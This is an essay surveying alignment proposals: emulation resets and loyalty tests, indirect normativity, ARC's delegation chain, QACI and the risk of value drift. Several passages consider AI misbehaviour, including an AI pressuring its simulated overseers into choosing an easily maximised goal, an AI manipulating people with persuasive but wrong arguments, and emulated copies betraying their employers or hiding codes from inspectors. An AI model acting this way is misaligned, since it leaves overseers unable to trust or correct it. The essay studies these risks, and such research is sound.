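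No employer can examine a human candidate this thoroughly, because a human remembers the earlier tests. But if ten thousand copies each get what looks like a safe chance to betray their employers and none takes it, the usual statistical rule supports only 95% confidence that the betrayal rate in such situations is below about 3 in 10,000. Shulman imagined copying a saved state billions of times, and at that rate a billion copies in the same situation could still produce 300,000 betrayals. These might all happen at once, because the copies share the same weaknesses. *The Age of Em* also predicts that emulations will suspect that any unusual experience is a loyalty test. This may keep them honest, but it makes a good test result harder to interpret.

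Drift can return when the work outlasts a single run, as with the adviser whose copies left notes for one another. For longer jobs, Shulman proposed letting a copy learn what it needs and then saving a new state. Each new state can differ a little from the one before, so the testers would have to repeat their examination every time and compare the result with both the original state and the previous one.

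Resets help indirectly against selection, by giving a government the means to enforce rules. Shulman pointed out that a state could staff its police, army and civil service with copies of a single tested mind, with as many as one copy to watch each resident. It could use them to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, or to limit the copying and modification of emulations. Two states that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, drawn from both sides' copies. The inspectors would run inside a program that both sides could read, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, which would make it difficult to hide codes in them, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets home. If enough states joined, they would form the kind of singleton Bostrom thought necessary.

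The method gives great power to whoever picks the template. Resets cannot constrain that person if he is a biological human or an emulation that nobody resets. Shulman said that the same copies could uphold a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictators have to worry that their soldiers will become disillusioned and refuse to fire on a crowd, but a dictator with resets could replace every soldier each morning with a copy that had no memory of the crowd.

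Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman describes a power that could destroy its rival in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard it as a large round of routine deletions and rebuild its population with the resources it captured.

Until someone achieves coordination, groups that fall behind may be unable to pay for their own hardware, so they have a strong reason to try alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values. The emulations who eventually agree on a world order may by then have values that few humans would share. Shulman advised selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with great care, and hoping that they reach agreement quickly, which could mean within a few years in an economy that doubles every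 month.

### Whether shared values would win

Hanson was not persuaded that competition leads to superorganisms on any large scale. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams and firms, but much less in nations. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values can diverge, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of resources. A group that keeps deleting its workers and returning to one template also loses most of what they learn, because there may be no known way to merge the lessons of a thousand specialised copies into a single mind.

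He also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains Shulman described. Before its creation, a copy could agree to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepted that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would share values more easily, but saw no reason for shared values to spread across a civilisation.

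This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms will take over by themselves. It is weaker against the narrower proposal to use resets for police and treaty inspectors, where a government might accept some loss of creativity because the job requires consistency more than invention. Contracts also don't stop selection. Hanson compared the situation to that of farmers, who for centuries faced starvation if they used their land badly and often lost out to more efficient neighbours. If he is right that no superorganism will grow large enough to impose order on the world, a permanent tyranny is less likely, but it is also less likely that anyone will stop competition from determining which values survive.

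### The values of the thousand

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition to fill most jobs with copies of about a thousand people. They would be very able workaholics who love their work, comparable to Olympic medallists or heads of state. At any moment, most emulations would be short-lived copies made for a task of a few hours. They would think of their ending less as death than as a decision about whether the task was worth remembering.

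Hanson argues that these minds would stay close to the range of human variation. He expects them to be less neurotic and less afraid of death than people today, and more honest, agreeable and law-abiding. This is partly because all the copies of one person would form a clan, which would be legally liable for its members and would police them to protect its reputation. Selection could therefore preserve some virtues, at least those that customers and employers pay for. Kindness to retired biological humans would need another basis, and Hanson relies mostly on the institutions that protect property. He expects these humans to live on their investments, far from the emulations' cities.

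The book aims to describe what will happen and contains little about what should happen. In June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson at Econlib to rate his imagined world on a scale from hell to paradise. Hanson answered that he was writing as an expert on facts, and that his own values should not affect how people judged the book. In his 2016 critique of the book at Econlib, Caplan thought Hanson's values had influenced it anyway. Hanson calls emulations the reader's descendants and says very little about biological humans. Caplan believed that almost everyone, like him, would count the biological humans as their descendants.

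In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander accepted much of Hanson's forecast but doubted that values would stay near the human range. Hanson allows for "tweaks" to emulated brains, such as reducing interest in sex. Alexander expected employers to go much further, by keeping workers permanently on something like a stimulant or directly controlling their feelings of reward. He thought most people would be horrified, but that employers could copy only the 1% who did not mind.

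He saw this as a step towards an economy with no human purposes in it. He pictured a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Later its shareholders are banks run by algorithms, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change makes the firm more profitable, but eventually its batteries no longer serve any human purpose, such as driving a child to football practice. Hanson's claim about human variation is compatible with this, because it applies to an early period that might last only a year or two of outside time. Employers who choose among existing people can go no further than the most extreme of them, but that limit disappears once employers can edit minds.

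### The copies that testers delete

Shulman's safeguards require someone to create many minds, deceive them and delete them. A year of continuous work by copies that each last an hour would involve 8,760 deletions, not counting the tests. If emulations matter morally, this could be a very great wrong.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) develops the objection through an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her makers combine scans from thousands of volunteers and adjust the result until it thinks coherently. They let her believe she has escaped into the real world, and watch what she does. When they dislike her choices, they erase her memory, alter her brain and test her again. They also roll her back to her most productive states. She goes through about ten million subjective years of this before consumers can use her.

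Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma's makers plausibly commit. Several apply directly to Shulman's method, including destruction, deception, surveillance and confinement. Bradley and Saad reject the defence that deleting Emma protects humanity, because many of the deleted versions posed no threat and the makers created any danger that the later ones posed. They argue that every obvious repair leaves problems, though they do not claim that an ethical process is impossible. If the makers kept backups instead of deleting versions, they would have to create still more minds and keep them safe indefinitely. They could compensate Emma with a great deal of pleasure, but a pleasant life for one copy does not make up for what they did to another. They could also train her to approve of her treatment, but she cannot have agreed to the training that produced her approval.

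Shulman's emulations are in a better position than Emma on this last point, because each would begin as an adult volunteer who could hear the plan and accept it before the scan. Some people would accept it sincerely. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys his body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with a view like that may regard deleting an hour-old copy as losing an hour's memories. This becomes harder to accept the longer the copy runs, since a reset after ten years destroys ten years of friendships and learning.

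The volunteer's agreement may still not cover everything done to the copies. A copy might change its mind partway through its run, and a reset would erase both the copy and its objection. The loyalty tests work only if the copies don't know which situations are real, so they can consent to deception in general but not to any particular case of it. Relying on volunteers also narrows the choice of template. Many people whom others would trust with great power might refuse to let millions of their copies be deleted, or to order the deletion of someone else's.

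## Defining an AI's goal by what a simulated human would conclude

An emulated adviser is useful only once someone has built one, and AGI will probably arrive first. But even without an emulation, an AI's designers could define its goal as whatever a particular human would conclude after thinking for a very long time, and leave the AI to work out what that conclusion would be. Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity, because the designers specify a process that would work out the right goal instead of stating the goal themselves.

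### What people would want if they knew more

The first well-known proposal was Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred choosing between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his "volition", because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known what was inside. A helper who gives Fred box A follows his instructions but doesn't give him what he wants.

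Correcting one false belief is easy, but it is much harder to say what Fred would want an AI to do if he comes from a tribe that has never heard of computers. The helper would have to imagine Fred after years of education, and today's Fred might not recognise that man. Yudkowsky called the difficulty of explaining the result to the present person "distance". A volition can also have "spread", if nobody can predict where the extrapolation will end, and "muddle", if it contradicts itself.

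Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should serve the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, especially when present-day people could not understand the reasons. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant successors would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, he thought the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably should stop them from destroying what they have. If the extrapolation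 became too chaotic, a young AI would have to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

The proposal covers all of humankind, so nobody has to pick one trustworthy individual, as a brain emulation project must. Yudkowsky did not explain how to do the extrapolation. He described it as "something complicated" that a generally intelligent AI would have to learn. He also thought designing an AI to pursue any such aim safely was harder than choosing the aim.

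### A precise goal that nobody can compute

Eight years later, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal of this kind exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His definition places a mathematical model of one person's brain, H, in a simulated environment, T, which gives the model a computer with unlimited memory and as much time as it needs. The simulated person eventually produces an output that fixes a number between 0 and 1. The AI tries to maximize this number, the utility U.

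The computer is the easiest part to define, because mathematicians already have exact descriptions of idealised computers. But the person could accidentally start a program that never finishes, and then he would never give an answer. T could stop any program that runs for more than a million years, which would protect him while he is learning. But eventually he must be able to run programs of any length, and there is no general way to tell which of them will finish.

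U is exact even though nobody could ever carry out this computation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it, but there is one right answer. Mathematicians know roughly what it is, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers below the limit is prime.

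Christiano hoped that an AI could likewise have well-founded beliefs about U without computing it. It could infer that a reasonable person would not want anyone tortured, and avoid torture from the start. On harder questions, it could study people or ask them.

An AI can try to raise U, even though U is a fixed mathematical quantity, because the simulated person and any companions he creates can make their answer depend on the AI. Suppose they study the AI's program, work out which action *a* it takes in our world, and return a score V(*a*) for the consequences. Then U = V(*a*), and the AI gets the highest U by choosing the action they would score highest. They could also choose to return a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a better design.

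Christiano wrote that he did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause terrible consequences. Even if the definition fails, its precision is useful because critics can identify which part they expect to fail.

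### Putting one person into a formula

A complete physical theory describes things like quantum states, not people or computers. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a work on how an agent could reason about a world that contains it, explains that picking out even one computer from such a description requires extra "bridge rules", which make the description much longer. Picking out one person's brain raises the same difficulty.

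Christiano's definition avoids this by starting from extensive data that the designers would collect about one person, including brain scans. It defines H as the result of an exhaustive search for a model that explains the data. The search would take impractically long, but nobody has to run it, since H only needs to be defined.

A model of a person's brain could reproduce every scan and still behave quite differently from him after a century in an unfamiliar place, particularly if the scans contain little information about how his brain changes as he learns. This is the difference between simulating a brain and emulating one, and in this case none of his friends can talk to the copy to check whether it acts like him.

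*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that choices about what to model are moral choices, even when they don't look like it. Hunger makes people less charitable and less able to think, which is a reason to leave it out of H, but being able to suffer hunger also helps people sympathise with others. Over centuries of reflection, a choice like this could change the answer a great deal, and an AI that pushes hard on a slightly wrong goal can end up far from what the right goal would favour. One reply is that good reasoning may lead to the same conclusion from many starting points. This would solve the problem, but nobody has shown that it's true.

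### Alone with an unlimited computer

Readers of Christiano's essay also doubted that the person would stay sane. One asked him to imagine a kidnapper locking him in a box for life to answer a moral question. After ten years, he might be mentally ill and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person would not be so badly off. With an unlimited computer, the person would probably start by making himself a very pleasant place to work. He could then find company by emulating himself or others, or simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them.

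These remedies bring their own problems. Someone who can have any pleasure he likes may put off the question forever. To build a community, he would have to create people, organise them into a productive society and keep everyone's values, including his own, from changing. One critic thought this far too hard for a single person. Simulating whole Earths would mean simulating the suffering on them, which a decent person might refuse to do. In 2004, Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating who someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, because people normally develop among other people. Christiano's simulated person begins in such a cell, although he has the means to leave it.

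He would also soon realise that he is hypothetical. Christiano conceded that this might change someone's view of how much hypothetical people matter. Another critic pointed out that human values may be largely selfish. If so, the people in the simulation could decide that the AI should benefit them instead of the biological humans who wrote the definition.

### A bargain between the AI and the simulated people

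Wei Dai, a programmer who has written extensively about decision theory, described the arrangement as a kind of trade. The AI can act in our world, but its only goal is a high value of U, the number the simulation outputs. The simulated people care about our world and can influence it only through their choice of U. If all goes well, the AI makes our world a good one and they give it a high U in return.

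But Dai worried that the AI might also use its bargaining power to get the simulated people to choose a U that is easy to maximise. It could do this without any communication between them, by adopting a policy of doing nothing useful unless U is easy to maximise. If the simulated people discovered this policy by studying the AI's program, they might decide to give in. Dai came to think that this was a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

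One participant answered that an AI cannot influence people who pay no attention to it, so at first the simulated people should neither run the AI's program nor take input from it. Christiano added that they would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. Dai accepted that the danger of running this AI inside the simulation was no different in kind from that of building any other unsafe AI there.

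This reply works for the early stages, but the simulated people must eventually study the AI, which may be cleverer than they are. If their answer did not depend on what the AI does, U would be a constant and the AI would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The outcome depends on their choosing the right moment to study it. Other powerful agents whose behaviour they predict might threaten them in a similar way. One participant in the online discussion *An argument against indirect normativity* agreed that a problem of this kind is a weakness of the approach.

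### Whether an AI could use the definition

Dai also doubted that the AI would make progress on such an abstract goal. He imagined replacing the brain data in the formula with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to turn back into it. The formula would also include an instruction to search all possible data for the match, so U would be the same number as before. People who knew what the designers had done could still tell that U disfavours torture, but an AI that had only the formula could not. So even if humans can reason about U, an AI may not be able to.

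Christiano's essay suggested that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. Dai replied that an AI with modest computing power would first need a usable model of a human, and that asking people would not help much either, because nobody knows how to express "torture" formally.

Another participant feared that an AI in this position would gather resources destructively before it found out what U favours. Dai was less worried, because he thought an AI able to see why it should take control of the world would probably also see that it should not wreck it. He thought it more likely that the AI would fail to do anything.

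Language models have weakened part of this objection, since even before anyone gives them a goal, they learn from human writing that people oppose torture. But developers shape these models through examples and feedback, and have no reliable way to make one pursue a goal written as a formula.

### Delegating one day at a time

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which revised the definition in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report is mainly about getting an AI to tell people honestly what it knows but they cannot see, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault after a thief has tampered with the camera. ARC wanted to know whether honest answers to such simple questions could guide an AI's choices about the distant future, which people today do not know how to judge.

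Its solution was a chain of delegation. Someone alive today considers the versions of herself who might exist in 24 hours, depending on what the AI does, and chooses the one she would most like to hand her decisions to, rather than judging the distant future herself. If one version has missed a meal and another has eaten, she will probably choose the one who ate. She may instead choose another person if she is about to die or thinks that person is wiser. Her delegate, H₁, chooses another, H₂, in the same way, and the chain continues for a long time. The AI predicts all these choices and takes the action that the last delegate, H_limit, would like best.

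In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano explained why he preferred this version. An AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about the 2012 formula, but it should find the new predictions fairly easy. Without knowing what people will eventually value, it can keep them safe, acquire resources that will be useful for many purposes, and wait for them to decide. A rival AI seeking power would need much the same foresight. The 2012 definition also relied on hypothetical people who were very unlike anyone who exists and might reach bad conclusions. The new delegates would live in the real world, protected by their AI, and ideally would have no reason to suspect they were hypothetical. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the report, states that the aim is to give people time and safety to decide what they want, and that the AI should not replace their moral deliberation.

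Small errors can still add up along the chain. ARC replies that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices each day affect who they are the next day. That is true, but the risk may be large. If each daily handover had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going permanently wrong, the chance of failure over a century would be about 31%.

Manipulation is harder to deal with, because a delegate may not notice it. ARC imagines a brilliant marketer designing a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. Nothing in those years looks wrong to her. ARC tentatively suggests comparing her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of them dislike the paperclip plan, so the AI should distrust the one who favours it.

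But the majority can also be wrong. Suppose people slowly go mad in any atmosphere except the normal one. An AI that considered many atmospheres would find that most versions of a person go mad, and might treat their conclusions as correct. ARC would therefore let the AI give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to.

The AI might also find it easier to make future people content than to serve them well, so ARC would have people in one possible future evaluate a different one. Christiano admitted to Dai that this might not work if people favour their own world. A future person who discovers a mistake in her past may not want to report it, because correcting the mistake would mean she never exists.

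ARC presented all this as a rough illustration. It depends on getting honest answers from an AI, and on asking the AI about worlds that it will never bring about, which ARC did not know how to do.

### Questions and answers that were never sent

Tamsin Leake's 2022 proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), returns to a goal written as mathematics but makes the person easier to find. The AI first generates a large file of random data, the "question", and sends it to a user. The user spends a day with the file and sends back another, the "answer". The AI starts to pursue its goal only after this exchange. The goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

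In one version, the first imagined question is what utility function represents human values. The user's imagined answer becomes the question for another imagined day, when he tries to improve it. This continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning he has finished, followed by a mathematical definition of the goal. The files can be any size, so he can also pass on software he has written. Leake suggested using longer intervals or letting many people work together.

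A file is a fixed string of data, which should be easier to locate in a physical description of the world than a brain or a moral concept. Orthogonal, the research organisation where Leake worked on QACI, compares this with making an AI produce diamonds, which would require a definition of a diamond that remains valid whatever the AI learns about physics. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson wrote out the proposal mathematically and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. Orthogonal's plan also requires an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it, which current training methods do not provide.

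The user lives before the AI starts work, so the AI cannot tamper with him, except perhaps through the kind of mutual prediction that worried Dai. He also spends each imagined day in his ordinary surroundings, rather than centuries alone. But the question he actually received was random noise, so whenever he opens a file that makes sense, he can infer that he is in an imagined day. This brings back the awareness of being hypothetical that Christiano had tried to remove.

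QACI also requires difficult work from someone who can think for only a day at a time. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests that the user could even choose the AI's decision theory, the rules it uses to weigh its options. Like the adviser whose operators replace him every morning, he would depend on notes, where his errors could build up.

### What becomes of the three objections

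Selection is the problem these definitions handle best. Nobody earns money by copying the simulated person, and no competitor displaces him if he thinks slowly or holds back. Selection could return if he fills his environment with a large society of emulations, some of whom multiply faster than others. The AI itself also still faces selection, because it may have to compete with AIs that have simpler goals. ARC tried to limit the disadvantage this creates by using predictions that a successful rival would need anyway.

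These proposals offer less protection against corruption. The person in Christiano's 2012 definition has no rivals to fear, but he has more power than any ruler in history, and the designers have to choose him without having seen him use such power. Orthogonal accepts that QACI hands power to its user, and says that if he wanted to maximise diamonds, the AI would do that. Coherent extrapolated volition would spread this risk across all of humankind, but it is an aim without a worked-out method.

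Value drift is the most serious remaining problem. Christiano's 2012 definition gives the person unlimited time, during which their values could change. ARC and Leake divide the time into days, which moves the drift into the chain of delegates or the notes. In Shulman's scheme, testers could stop an emulation, examine it and return it to a saved state. Nobody can do that with a person who exists only in a definition, so the designers would have to know in advance whether long reflection preserves someone's values.

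## Whether long reflection preserves human values

Anyone who thinks for a thousand years will change their mind about many things. A designer who ties an AI's goal to that person's final opinions assumes that most of these changes will be improvements. We can't check this assumption from the opinions alone, because sound reasoning and corruption can lead to the same belief.

### Learning, drift and manipulation

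Suppose Anna, Beth and Clara all eat pork, and ten years later all three think eating pork is wrong. Anna visited farms, read about how pigs feel pain, and could not reconcile what she found with her belief that cruelty to dogs is wrong. Beth moved to a town where hardly anyone eats meat, and pork slowly came to disgust her. Clara watched a series of short films that a campaign group had picked from thousands because they worked best on people like her.

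Anna learned something, because she changed her view in response to facts and arguments that bear on whether it is true. Beth drifted, at least if she would have rejected the change when she first moved to the town. The campaign group manipulated Clara by choosing what to show her based on how it would affect her, whether or not it gave her good reasons. Calling these changes learning, drift or manipulation doesn't settle whether eating pork is wrong. Clara may be right, but the way she reached her view gives her little reason to think so.

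A standard for telling these cases apart should not depend on already knowing the right answer about pork. It also can't rest on the women's own approval. Before she visited the farms, Anna might have rejected the change as firmly as the other two, and all three are content with their opinions now.

A better test is whether the same process could have produced the opposite view just as easily. If pork producers had hired the campaign group, it could have picked films that made Clara eat more pork. Beth would probably have grown fonder of pork in a town of pig farmers. But if Anna had found that pigs feel nothing, her visits would not have changed her opinion.

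This works well when a moral view rests on facts, but less well when the disagreement is purely moral, because nobody can change what is right and watch whether Anna's opinion follows. Good teachers also choose what to show their students, and Beth's neighbours may have given her sound arguments over dinner, so someone still has to judge which influences count as reasons. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks people understand this poorly. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he notes that direct brainwashing is obviously manipulative but emotional rhetoric is much harder to classify.

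### How small errors add up

Even if nobody manipulates the person who reflects, she will make mistakes. Suppose she revises her views once a year, and each revision has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that she never corrects. Her chance of having no such error after n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and about 2% after four thousand, the time Salamon hoped to give emulated researchers. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, her chance after four thousand years would be 67%. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the calculation cannot predict how reflection would go, but it shows how reliable each revision would have to be.

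Error correction matters more than the length of time. Let p be the yearly chance of falling into error, and r the yearly chance that someone in error notices and recovers. In the long run, the share of reflectors who are free of error settles at r / (p + r). With p at 0.1%, the results are:

| Yearly chance of recovering from an error | Free of error after 4,000 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
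| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% |

If people recover from errors ten times as fast as they make them, about nine in ten will be right at any given moment, however long they reflect. Critics, written records and the freedom to reopen old questions would all help people recover faster.

But some errors prevent people from correcting them. A person might conclude that further reflection is sinful, or that her critics are not worth hearing. Suppose that one error in twenty is like this, and that people recover from the rest at 1% a year. About 17% of them would be permanently stuck after four thousand years, and about 84% after forty thousand. Unlimited time would then be dangerous again, even though people correct most of their mistakes.

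Groups can do better than individuals if their members make different mistakes. If eleven independent reflectors each have a 91% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be wrong less than once in 5,000 cases. But if all eleven share a tenth of their errors, perhaps because they are copies of one person or learned from the same books, the majority will be wrong about 1% of the time, more than fifty times as often. Adding more members doesn't reduce these shared errors, and they are harder to suspect because the whole group agrees.

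The same problem arises for a proposal by a commenter on Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). The commenter suggested building a variety of models of philosophical reasoning, improving them until they consistently agreed with one another and with protected human reasoners, and then acting only on conclusions that most of them rated acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought of and so nobody would know to test for.

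### When the order of arguments decides

The error calculation assumes that there is a right answer to stray from. Reflection can also split without anybody making a mistake.

A person might score arguments for a view as positive and arguments against it as negative, but give half weight to any argument that contradicts the way she already leans. If she hears two equally good arguments, worth +2 and −2, their order decides her conclusion. If the favourable one comes first, she ends at 2 − 1 = +1 and accepts the view. If the unfavourable one comes first, she ends at −2 + 1 = −1 and rejects it. There is some sense in her habit, because people have good reason to be wary of claims that conflict with what they know. She could also undo the effect of the order by weighing both arguments afresh.

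She has no such remedy if the arguments are about how to reason. Suppose she has not decided what to do when a moral theory conflicts with her gut feelings. One argument is that gut feelings have often been mere prejudice, so a well-supported theory should prevail. Another is that grand theories have often been used to excuse atrocities, so a strong feeling of horror should prevail. If she accepts the argument for theory first, she will dismiss the other as an appeal to feelings, but if she accepts the argument for feelings first, she will reject the case for theory whenever its results horrify her. Two copies of her who heard these arguments in different orders could reason carefully for four thousand years and never agree, though each would approve of how she had turned out.

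Designers could at least detect this by giving many copies the arguments in different orders. Conclusions that every copy reaches would deserve more trust than those that depend on the order. ARC's idea of comparing a person with versions of herself who saw other advertisements works in a similar way. But when the copies disagree, the comparison does not show which to follow.

Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single set of values that someone would hold after ideal reflection, which philosophers sometimes call her idealised values. People with the same starting values might extend them in different ways when asked whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, and perhaps no way is objectively correct. They may still care a great deal about extending their values in a way they recognise as their own, without being able to describe it. Because other people may reflect differently,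 a designer who chooses whose values to idealise must also choose whose way of reflecting to use.

One of Dai's critics made a related distinction between being uncertain and being undecided. Someone uncertain about a question that has an answer can hope to find it through further research. Someone undecided between two incompatible ways of reasoning may feel much the same, but research can only clarify her choice, and eventually she has to make it. If many deep moral questions are like this, long reflection partly forms people's values and cannot simply preserve the ones they started with.

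### Why Dai distrusts human judgment

Many alignment proposals treat human judgment as the safe part of the system and the machine as the dangerous part. In two short posts in December 2018, Dai argued that this is a mistake. His case has three premises:

1. People's values are reliable only in situations fairly like those that formed them.
2. Powerful AI will take people far outside those situations, even when it is trying to help.
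3. Some people will use AI to change other people's values on purpose, and attack will be easier than defence.

He concluded that an AI could serve its users faithfully and still ruin their values.

The premise about reliability comes from an analogy with machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, or on a photograph that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He had once thought that people probably went wrong only occasionally, in unusual cases, but he came to suspect that they behave sensibly in only a small fraction of possible situations.

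His example is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved by accident. The player must decide whether he may shut the game down, whether saving it first makes a difference, and whether it matters that identical creatures exist in another copy. Human gut feelings did not evolve to handle such questions. Refusing to shut anything down is not a safe default either, because the computers might do more good running something else.

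A helpful AI could produce many such situations at once. It might give people power faster than they develop morally, or offer them entertainment they cannot resist. If it searched for whatever people like most, it might in effect be searching for inputs that fool them. It could also sincerely offer them a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

Dai pointed out that a deliberate manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target now believes or does what the manipulator wants. This makes it convenient to train an AI to manipulate people. A defender has no such measure, because he must distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. He could cut himself off from everyone, but people need discussion to improve their own views. Dai also thought that someone with simple values would have an advantage over someone with complicated values and many doubts, who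 has more to protect and is less sure what to protect.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy with image classifiers was weaker than it looks. People's quick reactions may fail in strange situations, but they can also reason slowly and notice when they are confused, and slow reasoning has already worked in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that slow reasoning might eventually reach the truth, given enough time and friendly company, but he thought it often goes wrong first and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would reach the truth. Intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but cults and Nazism show that one person can overcome both checks in another.

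Shah's evidence counts against the claim that human judgment fails almost everywhere outside familiar conditions. It is weaker evidence that human judgment would withstand a deliberate attack, because new natural environments are not designed to exploit people. An AI system that tests thousands of arguments on its targets might find the few that work.

### Why reflection needs a theory of reflection

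Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, added that a good long-term future probably requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. He listed five ways this might happen:

- People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
- They solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it reliable, and program that in.
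- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulated people.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before settling space, and humanity takes thousands or millions of years to think.
- AIs obey their users, and enough of those users care about philosophy to solve the problems eventually, without a disaster in the meantime.

Dai thought something was likely to go wrong on each of these paths, given human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating. One commenter objected that he was listing only the paths he could imagine. Another thought a pretty good future might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai accepted that people might get lucky in this way but did not want to rely on it. The second commenter's point limits Dai's argument, which supports the claim that people risk losing a great deal of value better than the claim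 that they are doomed without philosophical progress.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why Dai thinks understanding the method is so important. He describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It sometimes lets them handle unfamiliar cases without extrapolating blindly, but it is painfully slow. Unlike a mathematical dispute, which a proof can end, a philosophical dispute is always open to another objection.

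Dai compares philosophy to a kind of theoretical computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and the final output is correct. But it gives no signal when it has finished, so an observer cannot tell whether the current answer is final. A designer waiting for a simulated philosopher's conclusion has the same difficulty, because the philosopher may declare herself finished too soon or keep revising an answer that was right a thousand years earlier.

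An owner who doesn't know how such a machine works could protect it and let it run. For philosophy, this means shielding human thinkers from pressure and manipulation, either by halting technological progress or by placing simulated people somewhere safe. The owner could also try to train a copy on the machine's visible behaviour. To show why copying is risky, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas, evaluating ideas, and being changed by the ideas one encounters, which affects how one proposes and evaluates later ones.

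An AI might learn to evaluate arguments fairly well, and its designers could then have it search for the arguments with the highest scores. But such a search would also find bad arguments that exploit flaws in the evaluator, a danger Dai also sees for human judges. The other activities are harder to copy, because there are few examples of people producing important new ideas and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's mind. Without knowing what good philosophical reasoning consists of, designers could not tell whether a copy would eventually reach the same conclusions as the original.

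Dai wants people to understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics or science. An AI could then tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which would also help it tell learning from manipulation. His reasoning shows that designers could not be confident in an imitation of human philosophy, but not that the imitation would fail, and people have always done philosophy without a theory of it.

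### Whether the problem can wait

Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that thinking well is much harder than manipulating someone. But he treated this as a separate problem from getting an AI to try to do what its user wants, and chose to work on the latter. He described his disagreement with Dai as a mild one about which problems are more important and easier to make progress on. He thought that once people have AIs that really try to help them, they can use those AIs to study what corrupts values.

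He thought AIs would do most of the work on improving human deliberation in the long run, but that some of it couldn't wait because much damage could happen before then. He suggested learning more about which pressures distort people's values, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and setting careful defaults for technologies that might manipulate their users.

Shah put more weight on the AI's overseers. He expected those who care about philosophy to worry about changes in their own values, as many researchers already do. He thought that if they told a cooperative AI about this worry and were cautious enough, it would try not to corrupt them. He was much less sure about deliberate manipulation, which he thought might have to be addressed through policy and incentives.

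Dai replied that companies competing for customers may have to build AIs that serve incautious users. Shah conceded that if power stays with a few overseers instead, it may corrupt them. An AI that often has to ask for guidance could also do harm through its questions. Shah suggested that it could hold back the risky questions until it and the overseer had worked out which ones were dangerous. But they would need some idea of which questions to hold back before they had worked this out, and a mistake at that stage could affect the judgment they use to do it.

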